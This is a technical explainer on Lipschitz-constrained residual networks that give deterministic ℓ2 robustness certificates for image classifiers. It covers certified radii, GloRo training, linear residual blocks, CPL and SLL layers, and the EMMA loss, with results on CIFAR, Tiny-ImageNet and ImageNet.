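# Lipschitz residual networks for deterministic ℓ2 certification on ImageNet

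## What a Lipschitz certificate proves and how it is scored

A Lipschitz residual network is an image classifier whose output can change no faster than a known rate as its input changes. "Residual" means that layers add their results to their own inputs. Because the rate of change has a known limit, a single pass of an image through the network is enough to produce a certificate, which is a proof that no sufficiently small change to the image alters the predicted class.

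Interest in certificates grew because an attacker can often change an ordinary network's answer by altering an image so slightly that a person notices nothing. The altered image is called an adversarial example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026), a tutorial on the field, describes a pattern in which defences held up against the attacks known at the time, and then stronger or better-tuned attacks weakened them. A certificate proves that no alteration of an image up to a stated size can change the network's answer, even if the alteration comes from an attack that nobody has yet invented.

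For years such proofs worked only on small images. The standard large-scale test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers usually feed to networks at 224 × 224 pixels. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, reported the first deterministic certificates at that scale, using a network called LiResNet. Lipschitz networks have since grown to one to two billion parameters. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report gains in certified accuracy on ImageNet of up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models at the larger of the two commonly used radii.

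### From a margin to a radius

A classifier gives each class i a score f_i(x) for the image x and predicts the class j with the highest score. It is locally robust at x with radius ε if it also predicts j for every image within distance ε of x. Distance is the Euclidean (ℓ2) norm, written ‖·‖, of the difference between two images. It equals the square root of the summed squared differences over all colour values, which are scaled to run from 0 to 1. The margin over a rival class i is f_j(x) − f_i(x).

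A large margin on its own is no evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of an ordinary network, ResNet-56, around one image from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel pictures in ten classes. The margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded classifier had a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image. The ordinary network has no useful limit on how fast its margin can shrink, and the Lipschitz constant supplies one. For a function h, it is the smallest K such that

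‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

Any number larger than the Lipschitz constant also satisfies the inequality and is called a Lipschitz bound. Certificates rely on these bounds because computing the exact constant of a large network is impractical.

Let K_ji be a Lipschitz bound on the margin f_j − f_i. If an attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image, the margin loses at most K_ji · ‖δ‖:

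f_j(x + δ) − f_i(x + δ) ≥ f_j(x) − f_i(x) − K_ji · ‖δ‖.

The right-hand side stays positive while ‖δ‖ is smaller than the margin divided by K_ji, and until that point class i cannot overtake class j. The prediction is safe only if this holds for every rival, so the certified radius is the smallest of the ratios:

r(x) = min over i ≠ j of (f_j(x) − f_i(x)) / K_ji.

The structure of the network gives K_ji. Its last layer is linear: each class has a weight vector w_i, and the score f_i is the inner product of w_i with the features that the layers below produce, plus a constant. The margin is therefore the inner product of w_j − w_i with those features. When the features move by some distance, the margin moves by at most ‖w_j − w_i‖ times that distance. The features themselves move at most at the rate K_below, the Lipschitz bound of all the lower layers together. Hence

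K_ji = ‖w_j − w_i‖ · K_below.

K_below is the product of the layers' constants, because each layer multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most its own constant.

Many papers give a simpler formula with one bound K for the whole vector of scores. If that vector moves by a distance d, the difference between two of its entries changes by at most √2 · d, which happens when one entry falls as much as the other rises. The radius is then the margin divided by (√2 · K). This formula is valid, but K has to cover the direction the last layer stretches most, even if that direction has little to do with classes j and i. K_ji therefore never exceeds √2 · K when both are computed from the same layer bounds, and it can be much smaller. For example, take a two-class network whose weight vectors both have length 1 and an inner product of 0.5, with K_below equal to 1. Then K_ji is 1 and √2 · K is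 about 1.73, so dividing the margin by K_ji gives a radius 73% larger. If the weight vectors are perpendicular instead, the two formulas give the same radius.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) stated both certificates in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* and used the per-class one in their experiments. LiResNet also uses the per-class form. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) give the √2 · K form in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* and note that a tighter one exists. Comparing radii across papers therefore requires checking which formula each paper used.

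Suppose a network predicts "tabby cat" with a margin of 0.3 over "tiger cat", and K_ji for that pair is 1.2. The radius is 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.25. Papers on ImageNet usually report results at radii of 36/255, about 0.141, and 1. This image is certified at 36/255 but not at 1, which would require a margin of 1.2. A class other than the runner-up can set the radius. For example, a third class that trails by 0.4 but has K_ji = 2 would reduce it to 0.2. The choice of formula can also matter. If the whole network has K = 1, an image with a margin of 0.18 over "tiger cat" has a radius of 0.15 by the per-class formula and about 0.127 by the whole-network formula, so only the per-class formula certifies it at 36/255.

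### How large the two radii are

A 224 × 224 ImageNet image with three colour channels has 150,528 values. An attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each value by about 0.09 grey levels on the 255-step brightness scale when ε = 36/255, and by about 0.66 when ε = 1. Both changes are smaller than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

The attacker may also concentrate the change in a few colour values. A radius of 36/255 allows a shift of 36 levels in one value, or of one level in 1,296 values, which is under 1% of the picture. A radius of 1 allows a one-level shift in 65,025 values, about 43% of them. Brightening the whole picture by one grey level is a change of length 1.52, outside both radii. These narrow guarantees do not cover the larger changes that a rotation, a new camera or different weather would bring.

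The radius 36/255 came from work on small images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation of that size, spread evenly, changes each by about 0.65 levels. An even perturbation on ImageNet changes each value by about the same amount at ε = 1. Comparing ImageNet and CIFAR-10 results at 36/255 therefore means comparing perturbations that differ sevenfold per value.

### What certified accuracy counts

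Researchers score these networks by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the radius r(x) is at least ε. This metric is also called verified robust accuracy (VRA) or certified robust accuracy (CRA).

An image that fails in the second way may still be robust, because the Lipschitz bound is pessimistic. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower limit on the share of images that are truly robust. An actual attack gives an upper limit, since any image it breaks is not robust. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) reports both limits for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255. The network classified 77.0% of the test images correctly, and 69.2% under a standard attack that increases the loss in small steps. Its certified accuracy was 58.4%, so its true robust accuracy is between 58.4% and 69.2%. An ordinary network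 of the same design reached 85.7% on clean images and 31.9% under attack, with a certified accuracy of 0.0%.

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. If a network misclassifies a photograph of a wolf as a husky with a wide margin, the certificate guarantees the same wrong label throughout the ball around that photograph. Certifying correctness would require access to the true label at the time of use, and Brau and colleagues note that no current method comes close to that. Certified accuracy uses the test set's labels to determine which predictions are correct.

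The guarantee is deterministic, so if K_ji is a valid upper bound, no perturbation inside the radius changes the prediction. Randomized smoothing, which certifies the majority vote of a classifier over many noisy copies of an image, gives a probabilistic guarantee, and researchers usually set the chance of a false certificate at 0.1%. Leino and colleagues point out that some incorrect certificates are then to be expected over thousands of test images. These errors matter more for a malware filter, whose adversary can search for them, than for software that sorts photographs.

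### A class for images without a proof

The derivation so far takes a finished network and measures its radii. Ordinary training leaves those radii close to zero, so the certificate has to enter the training as well. Leino and colleagues did this with a method they called GloRo, for "globally robust". They add one artificial class, written ⊥, whose score is

f_⊥(x) = max over i ≠ j of (f_i(x) + ε · K_ji).

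f_⊥(x) is the highest score that any other class could reach, relative to class j, within distance ε of x. If f_j(x) ≥ f_⊥(x), the network outputs j. Otherwise it outputs ⊥, meaning "not certified". Rearranging the inequality gives r(x) ≥ ε, so at test time the extra class is equivalent to the certificate above.

Leino and colleagues use the ⊥ logit in training. They append a zero to each label, which makes ⊥ a wrong answer for every training image, and then apply an ordinary classification loss. The loss is high when the network picks the wrong class or picks the right class by too small a margin to certify. Because f_⊥ depends on K_ji, gradient descent lowers the Lipschitz bound where that reduces the loss, without constraining any individual layer. Later losses such as EMMA change how training penalizes rival classes but leave the test-time certificate unchanged.

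The method makes the network output ⊥ instead of a class for any image within ε of a boundary between two classes. This lowers accuracy only if real images lie there. If the ⊥ class is built with radius ε/2, two images at most ε apart, anywhere in the input space, can never receive different class labels. The midpoint between them lies within ε/2 of both, so their certificates guarantee that it has the same class as each of them, and the two classes must be the same.

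GloRo uses a global Lipschitz bound, which holds over all possible inputs. The network may be steep in regions that contain no images, in which case the bound shrinks every radius unnecessarily. A local bound, which covers only the ball around a given image, avoids this, but it has to be computed separately for each image, and its memory use grows with batch size. Leino and colleagues prove that whenever local bounds can certify a finite set of points, some other classifier gives the same predictions on those points and certifies all of them with a global bound. The construction uses the fact that robust points with different labels lie more than 2ε apart. It makes the score grow in proportion to the distance from the boundary between them, so the slope is the same everywhere.

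The theorem guarantees that such a classifier exists, but training may fail to find it. Measurements suggest that a loose layer-by-layer product is often the larger problem. On an ordinary network, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that the computed bound was 39.9 times the global constant, while the global constant was only 1.13 times the local one. GloRo training brings the computed bound considerably closer to the global constant. For the CIFAR-10 network of Leino and colleagues, the computed bound was 15.8, and a numerical search found a slope of 11.0, about 70% of the bound. On Tiny-ImageNet, a 64-pixel set with 200 classes, the slope found was 47% of the bound. If the true constant on CIFAR-10 were 11.0, certified accuracy would rise from 58% to about 64%.

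### Why proofs stopped at 64 pixels

The table shows how far deterministic methods had come when LiResNet appeared, using the earlier results that Hu and colleagues collected for their comparison.

| Dataset | Image side (pixels) | Classes | 36/255 spread evenly (grey levels per value) | Best earlier certified accuracy at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 10 | 0.65 | 65.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 | 100 | 0.65 | 36.5% |
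| Tiny-ImageNet | 64 | 200 | 0.32 | 23.4% |
| ImageNet | 224 | 1,000 | 0.09 | none |

The two CIFAR results came from a network with 236 million parameters, far more than its competitors had, and the Tiny-ImageNet result came from one with about 2 million. All of these methods could in theory be applied to ImageNet, but practical obstacles, which differed by method, prevented it.

One family of methods makes every convolution orthogonal, so that it preserves the length of its input and has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. Each training step must rebuild the orthogonal weights and compute gradients through that construction. Hu and colleagues found that three such methods, BCOP, Cayley and SOC, did not easily fit into memory with 224 × 224 × 3 images.

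Methods with local bounds were slow and used a lot of memory. Leino and colleagues measured one of them, BCP, on Tiny-ImageNet. An epoch took 799 seconds, compared with 40 for GloRo, and each image in a batch used 715 megabytes of memory, compared with 10. An ImageNet image has about twelve times as many pixels, so BCP would need nearly 9 gigabytes per image if memory grew in proportion. An older method based on convex relaxation had already run out of memory on Tiny-ImageNet.

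GloRo avoided both problems. On most of the benchmarks it needed at most about 50% more memory than ordinary training, and it was already running on Tiny-ImageNet in 2021. But bigger networks did not improve its results. Hu and colleagues trained plain convolutional networks with GloRo on CIFAR-10 and got 64.0% certified accuracy with 6 blocks of layers and 59.2% with 12. With 18 blocks, training failed to converge. Conventional residual networks stayed at about 60% at all three depths. The orthogonal methods also lost certified accuracy beyond a certain depth on CIFAR-100.

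This was a serious obstacle because theory suggests that robust networks should benefit more from size than ordinary ones do. Hu and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke that a smooth decision boundary can require more parameters than a non-smooth one by a factor equal to the number of input values, which is 150,528 on ImageNet. Hu, Leino and colleagues suspect that multiplying the layer bounds together makes depth less useful, because even slight overestimates compound. If each layer's bound is 10% too high, the final bound is about three times too large after twelve layers, and training then flattens the network to compensate for steepness that it does not have. By 2021 GloRo needed little enough compute to try on larger images, but it still lacked an architecture that improved with depth.

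## Choosing the residual block: why the branch is linear

Residual connections made it possible to train very deep ordinary image classifiers. A residual block computes r(x) = x + g(x). A skip path carries the input x forward unchanged, and a branch g, usually two or three convolutions with activations between them, adds a correction. During training, the gradient also flows back along the skip path, so it reaches the early layers. GloRo training can use such blocks because it needs only a Lipschitz bound for the sum. But ordinary residual networks trained this way certified fewer images than shallow, plain convolutional networks, and Hu and colleagues argue that the bound is the cause.

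### Where the bound 1 + K_g goes wrong

Take two inputs that differ by a vector v, and suppose the branch outputs for them differ by u. The block's outputs then differ by v + u. If K_g is a Lipschitz bound on the branch, u is at most K_g times as long as v, and the triangle inequality gives

‖v + u‖ ≤ ‖v‖ + ‖u‖ ≤ (1 + K_g) · ‖v‖.

So 1 + K_g is a valid bound for the block. The exact length, however, depends on the angle between the two vectors:

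‖v + u‖² = ‖v‖² + ‖u‖² + 2⟨v, u⟩.

The length of v + u reaches the bound (1 + K_g) · ‖v‖ only if u has its maximum length, K_g · ‖v‖, and points the same way as v. For example, if K_g is 0.5 and v has length 1, the bound is 1.5 whatever the direction of u. When u has its maximum length of 0.5, the sum has length 1.5 if u points the same way as v, √1.25 (about 1.118) if u is at a right angle to v, and 0.5 if u points the opposite way.

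Hu and colleagues call alignment unlikely because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. This argument is a heuristic, since a Lipschitz constant describes the worst direction, not a random one. A branch that multiplies its input by 0.5 reaches the bound of 1 + K_g. But a weight matrix without special symmetry generally maps the direction it stretches most to a different one, and then the bound is too high.

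A two-by-two example shows how much this can cost. Let the branch multiply its input by

W = [[0, −0.5], [0.5, 0]],

which turns every vector by 90 degrees and halves it. Its norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, is 0.5, so the usual bound is 1 + ‖W‖ = 1.5. The block as a whole multiplies its input by I + W = [[1, −0.5], [0.5, 1]], where I is the identity matrix, and the norm of that matrix is 1.118. For one block the overestimate is about a third. Over 12 such blocks the usual bound is 1.5¹², about 130, and the product of the exact norms is 1.118¹², about 3.8. The loose version therefore makes every certified radius 34 times smaller. An image that deserved a radius of 0.5 would get 0.015.

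The loose bound also distorts training. The value 1 + K_g is never below 1, and training can lower it only by shrinking the branch. If the branch shrinks to zero, the block just copies its input. In an ordinary block, K_g is also an overestimate, because it is the product of the bounds of two or more convolutions.

### Folding the skip path into the kernel

Hu and colleagues removed the nonlinearity from the branch and kept a single convolution:

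r(x) = x + Conv(x).

They call this a linear residual block. Both terms are linear in x, so their sum is a single linear map, which is also a convolution. Its kernel is the original kernel plus an identity kernel, which has a 1 at the center wherever the input and output channels are the same and zeros everywhere else. For a 3 × 3 convolution with 256 channels, this adds 1 to each of 256 weights, out of 589,824 in total.

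A one-dimensional example with one channel shows how folding tightens the bound. Let the branch kernel be [0.1, −0.3, 0.1], applied along a long row of pixels. The branch amplifies a pattern by at most 0.5, reached when the pattern alternates in sign from pixel to pixel, so the usual bound for the block is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Adding the skip connection to the center weight gives the folded kernel [0.1, 0.7, 0.1], which amplifies by at most 0.9. The block therefore shrinks every input, even though the usual bound allows it to amplify by 1.5.

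Power iteration estimates the norm of the folded convolution by repeatedly applying the convolution and its transpose to a vector. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so it needs more care in a sound certificate than in a training step. An ordinary residual block cannot be folded this way, because an activation inside the branch makes the branch act as a different matrix in different regions of the input space, so there is no single matrix to add the identity to.

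Folding removes the overestimate within each block. The overall bound is still a product over blocks, and it is still only an upper bound because the direction one block stretches most may not be the direction the next block stretches most.

### MinMax between the blocks

A stack of linear blocks would still be one linear map, so LiResNet places a MinMax activation after each block, outside the branch, where it does not interfere with the folding. MinMax splits the channels into pairs and puts the larger value of each pair first, so (−1, 3) becomes (3, −1).

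The more common activation, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. ReLU and MinMax are both 1-Lipschitz, meaning they never increase the distance between two inputs, so both give valid certificates. But ReLU also zeroes the gradient wherever its input is negative, so the network can use less of the allowed slope than it can with MinMax. MinMax only reorders values, so its matrix of derivatives is a permutation matrix, which leaves the length of a gradient unchanged.

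In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) studied networks with a single output, weight matrices of norm at most 1, and activations that, like ReLU, are elementwise, nondecreasing and 1-Lipschitz. They proved that if the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear, so it cannot compute even the absolute value |x|.

To compute |x|, suppose the first layer maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2), which has norm 1. MinMax turns this into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and a final layer with weights (1/√2, −1/√2) returns |x|. With ReLU instead of MinMax, one of the two values becomes zero, and the best final layer of norm 1 returns |x|/2. The bound on the network is 1 either way, but the ReLU version has half the slope, so its margins and certified radii are half as large. Anil and colleagues also saw the effect in training. Under tight norm constraints,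 ReLU networks kept most of their activations positive, where ReLU is the identity, and so lost much of their ability to compute nonlinear functions.

The theorem covers networks whose layers all have norm at most 1, a limit that GloRo training does not impose on individual layers. The argument still applies because the certificate divides by the product of the layer norms, and any slope lost in an activation widens the gap between that product and the network's true rate of change. Hu and colleagues adopted MinMax without publishing a comparison against ReLU in their own architecture.

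### Two scale factors on the branch

The block that Hu and colleagues trained has two additions:

y = x + (1/√L) · β · Conv(x),

where L is the number of blocks in the main part of the network and β holds one learned multiplier for each channel. Ordinary residual networks rely on normalization layers to keep the size of the signal stable, and LiResNet has none. Both factors come from earlier research on residual networks without normalization. The multiplier does the rescaling that a batch normalization layer usually does after it has standardized the values. Neither factor breaks the linearity. To fold the block, one multiplies the weights of each output channel by its β and by 1/√L, and then adds the identity as before.

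The factor 1/√L matters because growth compounds with depth. Suppose each branch rotates its input by 90 degrees without changing its length, and β = 1. Without scaling, each block lengthens its input by a factor of √2, so the Lipschitz constant is 64 for 12 blocks and 262,144 for 36. With scaling, the constants are 1.62 and 1.64, and they stay below √e ≈ 1.65 at any depth. The usual bound of 1 + K_g per block would hide most of this benefit, since even with scaling it gives 21 for 12 blocks and 257 for 36. The constant would grow as fast as this bound if each branch's output pointed in the same direction as its input, so scaling does not guarantee a small constant, and the training loss has to keep it down.

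Hu and colleagues say that these techniques improve performance. They give no runs that isolate either one.

### Three kinds of block at equal depth

Hu and colleagues trained three networks that differed only in the block, to test whether the gain came from the block or from the training method. All had 256 channels and used GloRo training with the EMMA loss, which penalizes every rival class at once. The plain convolutional network (ConvNet) used one 3 × 3 convolution in place of each block. The ordinary residual network (ResNet) used x + β · Conv(MinMax(Conv(x))), with β starting at zero because that worked best for it. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered images, then certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, both in percent.

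| Dataset | Block type | 6 blocks | 12 blocks | 18 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet | 79.9 / 65.5 | 80.4 / 66.3 | 81.0 / 66.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 77.9 / 64.0 | 72.5 / 59.2 | did not converge |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary ResNet | 74.2 / 60.3 | 74.0 / 60.0 | 73.9 / 60.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | LiResNet | 53.6 / 37.2 | 54.2 / 37.8 | 54.3 / 38.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ConvNet | 51.8 / 36.5 | 50.6 / 35.0 | did not converge |
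| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary ResNet | 48.4 / 33.5 | 48.1 / 33.5 | 48.2 / 33.6 |

Tripling the number of blocks changes the ordinary ResNet's certified accuracy by at most 0.3 points, even though each block contains two convolutions. This would be expected if the loose bound had pushed the branches close to zero, but Hu and colleagues did not publish the sizes of the trained branches. The ConvNet has an exact norm for every layer and does well when shallow, but each added layer makes it harder to train.

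With 6 blocks, LiResNet beats the ConvNet by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on CIFAR-100. With 12 blocks, its lead grows to 7.1 and 2.8 points, mostly because the ConvNet gets worse. When each design uses its best depth, 18 blocks for LiResNet and 6 for the ConvNet, LiResNet leads by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on CIFAR-100.

Hu and colleagues then made LiResNet deeper still, again with 256 channels, and added Tiny-ImageNet. Certified accuracy at 36/255 was as follows.

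| Blocks | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 65.5% | 37.2% | 29.8% |
| 12 | 66.3% | 37.8% | 30.3% |
| 18 | 66.6% | 38.0% | 30.6% |
| 24 | 66.8% | 38.2% | 30.7% |
| 30 | 66.9% | 38.4% | 30.6% |
| 36 | 66.9% | 38.3% | 30.4% |

The linear block made deep networks trainable, but most of the gain from depth came by 18 blocks. Doubling the depth to 36 blocks added 0.3 points on each CIFAR set and lowered the score by 0.2 points on Tiny-ImageNet. Widening the network worked about as well as deepening it for a similar number of weights. A network with 12 blocks and 512 channels scored 66.9%, 38.3% and 30.6% on the three datasets, nearly matching 36 blocks with 256 channels.

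A smaller experiment with a modified Transformer also favored the linear branch. A Transformer alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, and each feed-forward layer is an ordinary residual block. Attention multiplies functions of the input together, so its rate of change has no upper limit. Hu and colleagues replaced it with a fixed, learned mixing of image patches, then compared feed-forward layers with ordinary and linear branches. The ordinary version scored 62.6% on CIFAR-10 and 33.7% on CIFAR-100, and the linear version scored 63.3% and 36.5%. Both scored below LiResNet.

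Nobody has published this comparison of blocks on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained a single configuration there, with 12 blocks and 588 channels, so the case for the linear branch at 224 pixels is inferred from results on small images. The inference is more plausible because LiResNet's first layer reduces images from all four datasets to a 16 × 16 grid of features, so the residual blocks always work on grids of the same size. The content of the features and the number of classes still differ. The closest evidence comes from the Tiny-ImageNet runs, which have 200 classes, and added depth helped least in those runs.

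### The objection that it is only a convolution

LiResNet is equivalent to a plain convolutional network in the functions it can compute, because x + Conv(x) folds into one convolution. Conversely, any convolution that keeps the number of channels and the grid size equals the identity plus some other convolution. At test time, one can fold every block and run the network without skip paths.

Hu and colleagues accept the equivalence but argue that the form still affects learning. They compare it to convolutions, which are dense layers with many weights fixed at zero and the rest shared, yet train very differently from dense layers. They argue that the skip path helps gradients travel through a deep stack. They also respond to the worry that linear branches make the network less expressive. A network with a fixed number of layers can put all of them in one block (a plain ConvNet), two or three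 in each block (an ordinary ResNet), or one in each block (a LiResNet). Shorter blocks restrict the network more, but they allow greater depth, which makes up for the restriction.

The runs with 12 and 18 blocks support the first reply. The ConvNet could represent the same layers as LiResNet, but it scored 7.1 points lower at 12 blocks on CIFAR-10 and could not be trained at 18. This is because a plain convolution with small weights weakens the signal, so little of it is left after 18 layers, while a linear residual block with small weights is close to the identity and passes the signal on almost unchanged.

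The ablation does not show which part of the design gives LiResNet its advantage over the ConvNet. Adding a fixed identity to a kernel does not change the gradient with respect to its weights. Apart from the scale factors and any weight decay, training a linear residual block is therefore the same as training a plain convolution that starts from the identity plus small random weights. The ConvNet in the comparison also lacked the multiplier β and the factor 1/√L. A plain ConvNet that started near the identity might have closed much of the gap, but Hu and colleagues do not report one. They acknowledge earlier networks, such as DiracNet and RepVGG, that trained with skip paths and then merged them into the convolutions, and say that those were designed for easier optimization and LiResNet for tighter bounds. The tighter bound does explain the advantage over the ordinary ResNet, but the ConvNet's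 layers already have exact norms, so LiResNet's whole advantage over it has to come from easier optimization.

### Nonlinear branches that are safe by design: CPL and SLL

A linear branch is one way to avoid the bound 1 + K_g. Another is to keep the nonlinearity and choose the branch so that the sum provably has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, did this with the Convex Potential Layer, or CPL:

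z = x − (2 / ‖W‖²) · Wᵀ σ(Wx + b),

where σ is ReLU, b is a vector of constants and Wᵀ is the transpose of W. The same matrix appears on both sides of the activation, and the minus sign makes the branch pull against the input.

With ReLU, the layer acts near almost any input as the matrix I − (2/‖W‖²) · WᵀDW, where D is diagonal with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each of the others. WᵀDW is symmetric and its eigenvalues lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so the eigenvalues of the full matrix lie between −1 and 1. The layer therefore never increases the distance between two inputs. Meunier and colleagues derived the formula by treating each layer as one step of gradient descent on a convex function, which never moves two starting points further apart if the step is small enough.

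Their analysis also explains the 90-degree example. The matrix W there is skew-symmetric, meaning its transpose equals its negative. A skew-symmetric branch produces an output perpendicular to its input, so a step x + Wx lengthens every difference that W does not map to zero. In this framework, two of the earlier orthogonal layers, Cayley and SOC, take the same step more carefully so that lengths stay exactly the same.

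The CPL formula also shows that a ReLU inside a residual branch can avoid the loss of gradient that Anil and colleagues described. In one dimension, with W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2 · ReLU(x) = −|x|, whose slope has magnitude 1 on both sides of zero. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) proves more generally that residual networks with ReLU and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can approximate any scalar-valued 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region. The case against ReLU thus applies to plain stacks and to LiResNet, which places the activation outside the branch.

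CPL has its own weakness, because ‖W‖² sets the scale for every unit. When the relevant units are active, the layer reverses a direction that W stretches by the full ‖W‖ and preserves its length, but it erases a direction that W stretches by ‖W‖/√2, whose eigenvalue is 1 − 2 · ½ = 0. Meunier and colleagues acknowledge that the true Lipschitz constant of their networks may therefore be well below 1, and suggest this as a reason CPL does much better under attack than its certificates imply. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.8, their smallest network kept over 10 points more accuracy under attack than a network of SOC layers, although their certified accuracies were close.

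Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, replaced the single number with a separate scale for each unit. Their SDP-based Lipschitz Layer, or SLL, is

z = x − 2 · Wᵀ T⁻¹ σ(Wx + b),

where T is a diagonal matrix, and the layer is safe whenever T − WWᵀ has no negative eigenvalue. CPL is the case in which every entry of T is ‖W‖². SLL computes each entry from sums of the absolute values in WWᵀ, weighted by extra learned parameters, and needs no power iteration. If the rows of W are perpendicular but have different lengths, each unit gets exactly the scale it needs and none of the directions they cover is erased.

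The proof requires an activation that acts on each value separately and has a slope between 0 and 1. MinMax fails this condition because each output depends on two inputs, so a CPL or SLL branch that uses it loses the guarantee. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) extends a related numerical method, which estimates the Lipschitz constant of a finished network, to MinMax-family activations. SLL layers also cannot change the number of channels or the grid size by themselves. *Orthogonium* (2026), a paper on a software library of 1-Lipschitz layers, works around this by merging an SLL layer with orthogonal convolutions that do the resizing. LiResNet's main stack keeps both constant, so this limit would affect only its first and last layers.

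The best CIFAR-10 result reported before LiResNet, 65.8% from the largest SLL network, was too high. The code added 0.000001 to one denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the layer was no longer provably 1-Lipschitz. Hu and colleagues found the error, and Araujo and colleagues published corrected results of 64.6% and 64.8% for two ways of repairing it. At a radius of 1, the result fell much further, from 27.3% to about 21%. The repaired network is only slightly ahead of the largest CPL network, which also has 236 million parameters and reached 64.4%. A LiResNet with 5 million parameters also reached 64.4%, though with a different loss and training schedule.

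Hu and colleagues also put SLL layers into their own layout of 12 blocks and 512 channels. Certified accuracy was 59.5% on CIFAR-10 and 30.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 66.9% and 38.3% for the linear blocks. They conclude that SLL's earlier scores came mainly from its very large size.

The swap is weaker evidence than the gap of seven to eight points suggests, because Hu and colleagues report it in a footnote without training settings, and the layout had been developed for linear blocks. Size alone cannot explain the result either. The smallest SLL network of Araujo and colleagues has 41 million parameters, slightly fewer than the 49 million of the LiResNet with this layout, and after the correction it certified 62.7% to 62.8% on CIFAR-10 and about 34.7% on CIFAR-100. SLL layers therefore do three to five points better in a network designed for them than in the LiResNet layout. When each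 kind of block is used in its own layout at roughly equal size, the linear block leads by about four points on both datasets, and some of that lead may come from the EMMA loss.

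## Choosing a loss that handles a thousand classes

The comparisons of residual blocks all used the same loss, EMMA (Efficient Margin Maximization). Hu and colleagues designed it because the original GloRo loss became less effective as the number of classes grew. On ImageNet, a certificate at radius ε requires a large enough margin over all 999 other classes.

### The original loss works on one rival at a time

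Classifiers normally train on cross-entropy. This loss exponentiates the scores, divides each result by their sum to get a probability for every class, and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class y. Leino and colleagues applied it to the ordinary scores plus the extra score f_⊥:

loss = −log [ exp(f_y) / (Σ_i exp(f_i) + exp(f_⊥)) ].

For a correctly classified image, f_⊥ is the largest value of f_i + ε · K_yi among the incorrect classes, so the loss uses the Lipschitz bound only for the class that attains it. The other incorrect classes contribute only their ordinary scores, which don't account for how much a perturbation could raise them.

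Leino and colleagues got higher certified accuracy from a second loss, GloRo-TRADES, which they modelled on the adversarial training method TRADES. It is the sum of two terms. The first is the ordinary cross-entropy, which rewards correct predictions. The second, multiplied by a weight λ, rewards robust predictions and treats whatever class the network predicts as the correct one. The original TRADES underestimates the robust error because it searches for adversarial images and can miss some. GloRo-TRADES overestimates it because it relies on the Lipschitz bound. Like the first loss, it uses f_⊥, so it applies the bound to a single rival class.

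Suppose an image of class 1 has scores 2.0, 1.8 and 1.9 for classes 1, 2 and 3, with K_12 = 1.0, K_13 = 2.0 and a training radius of 72/255 (about 0.282), twice the usual test radius. Within that radius, the highest possible score is 2.082 for class 2 and 2.465 for class 3, so f_⊥ is 2.465 and the cross-entropy version of the loss is 1.46. Lowering K_13 reduces this loss, but lowering K_12 does not change it, even though class 2 also prevents certification because its radius is only 0.2. Once training has brought class 3's highest possible score below class 2's, class 2 sets f_⊥ and training starts to lower its score instead. By then, class 3's may have started to rise again.

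Hu and colleagues trained a LiResNet with GloRo-TRADES and checked after each epoch whether the runner-up class for each image had changed since the previous one. During the first 100 epochs, it changed for more than 30% of the images in the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet and about 10% in CIFAR-10. They argue that these changes make training less efficient at best, and at worst cause one epoch to undo the progress of the previous one.

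The measurement shows that the target changes, but not how much this reduces accuracy. Some turnover is unavoidable with 200 classes, because more of them have nearly equal scores. Hu and colleagues also counted changes in the class with the second-highest score, which is not always the class that supplies f_⊥, because a class with a lower score and a larger K can produce the maximum.

### EMMA gives every rival its own margin

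EMMA first computes the radius that the network can currently certify against each rival i:

κ_i = (f_y − f_i) / K_yi.

It then limits this number to the range from 0 to ε. Call the result ε̃_i. The loss is a cross-entropy in which every rival receives the largest gain it could make within its own radius ε̃_i:

loss = −log [ exp(f_y) / Σ_i exp(f_i + ε̃_i · K_yi) ].

The sum includes the true class, for which ε̃ is 0.

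If a rival outscores the true class, κ_i is negative, the limit sets ε̃_i to 0, and the rival keeps its ordinary score. The network therefore has to learn to score the true class above that rival before the loss adds any robustness margin against it. If the true class leads but the radius κ_i is below ε, the rival gains κ_i · K_yi, which equals f_y − f_i and raises its score exactly to f_y. If the radius is at least ε, the rival gains ε · K_yi and stays at or below f_y.

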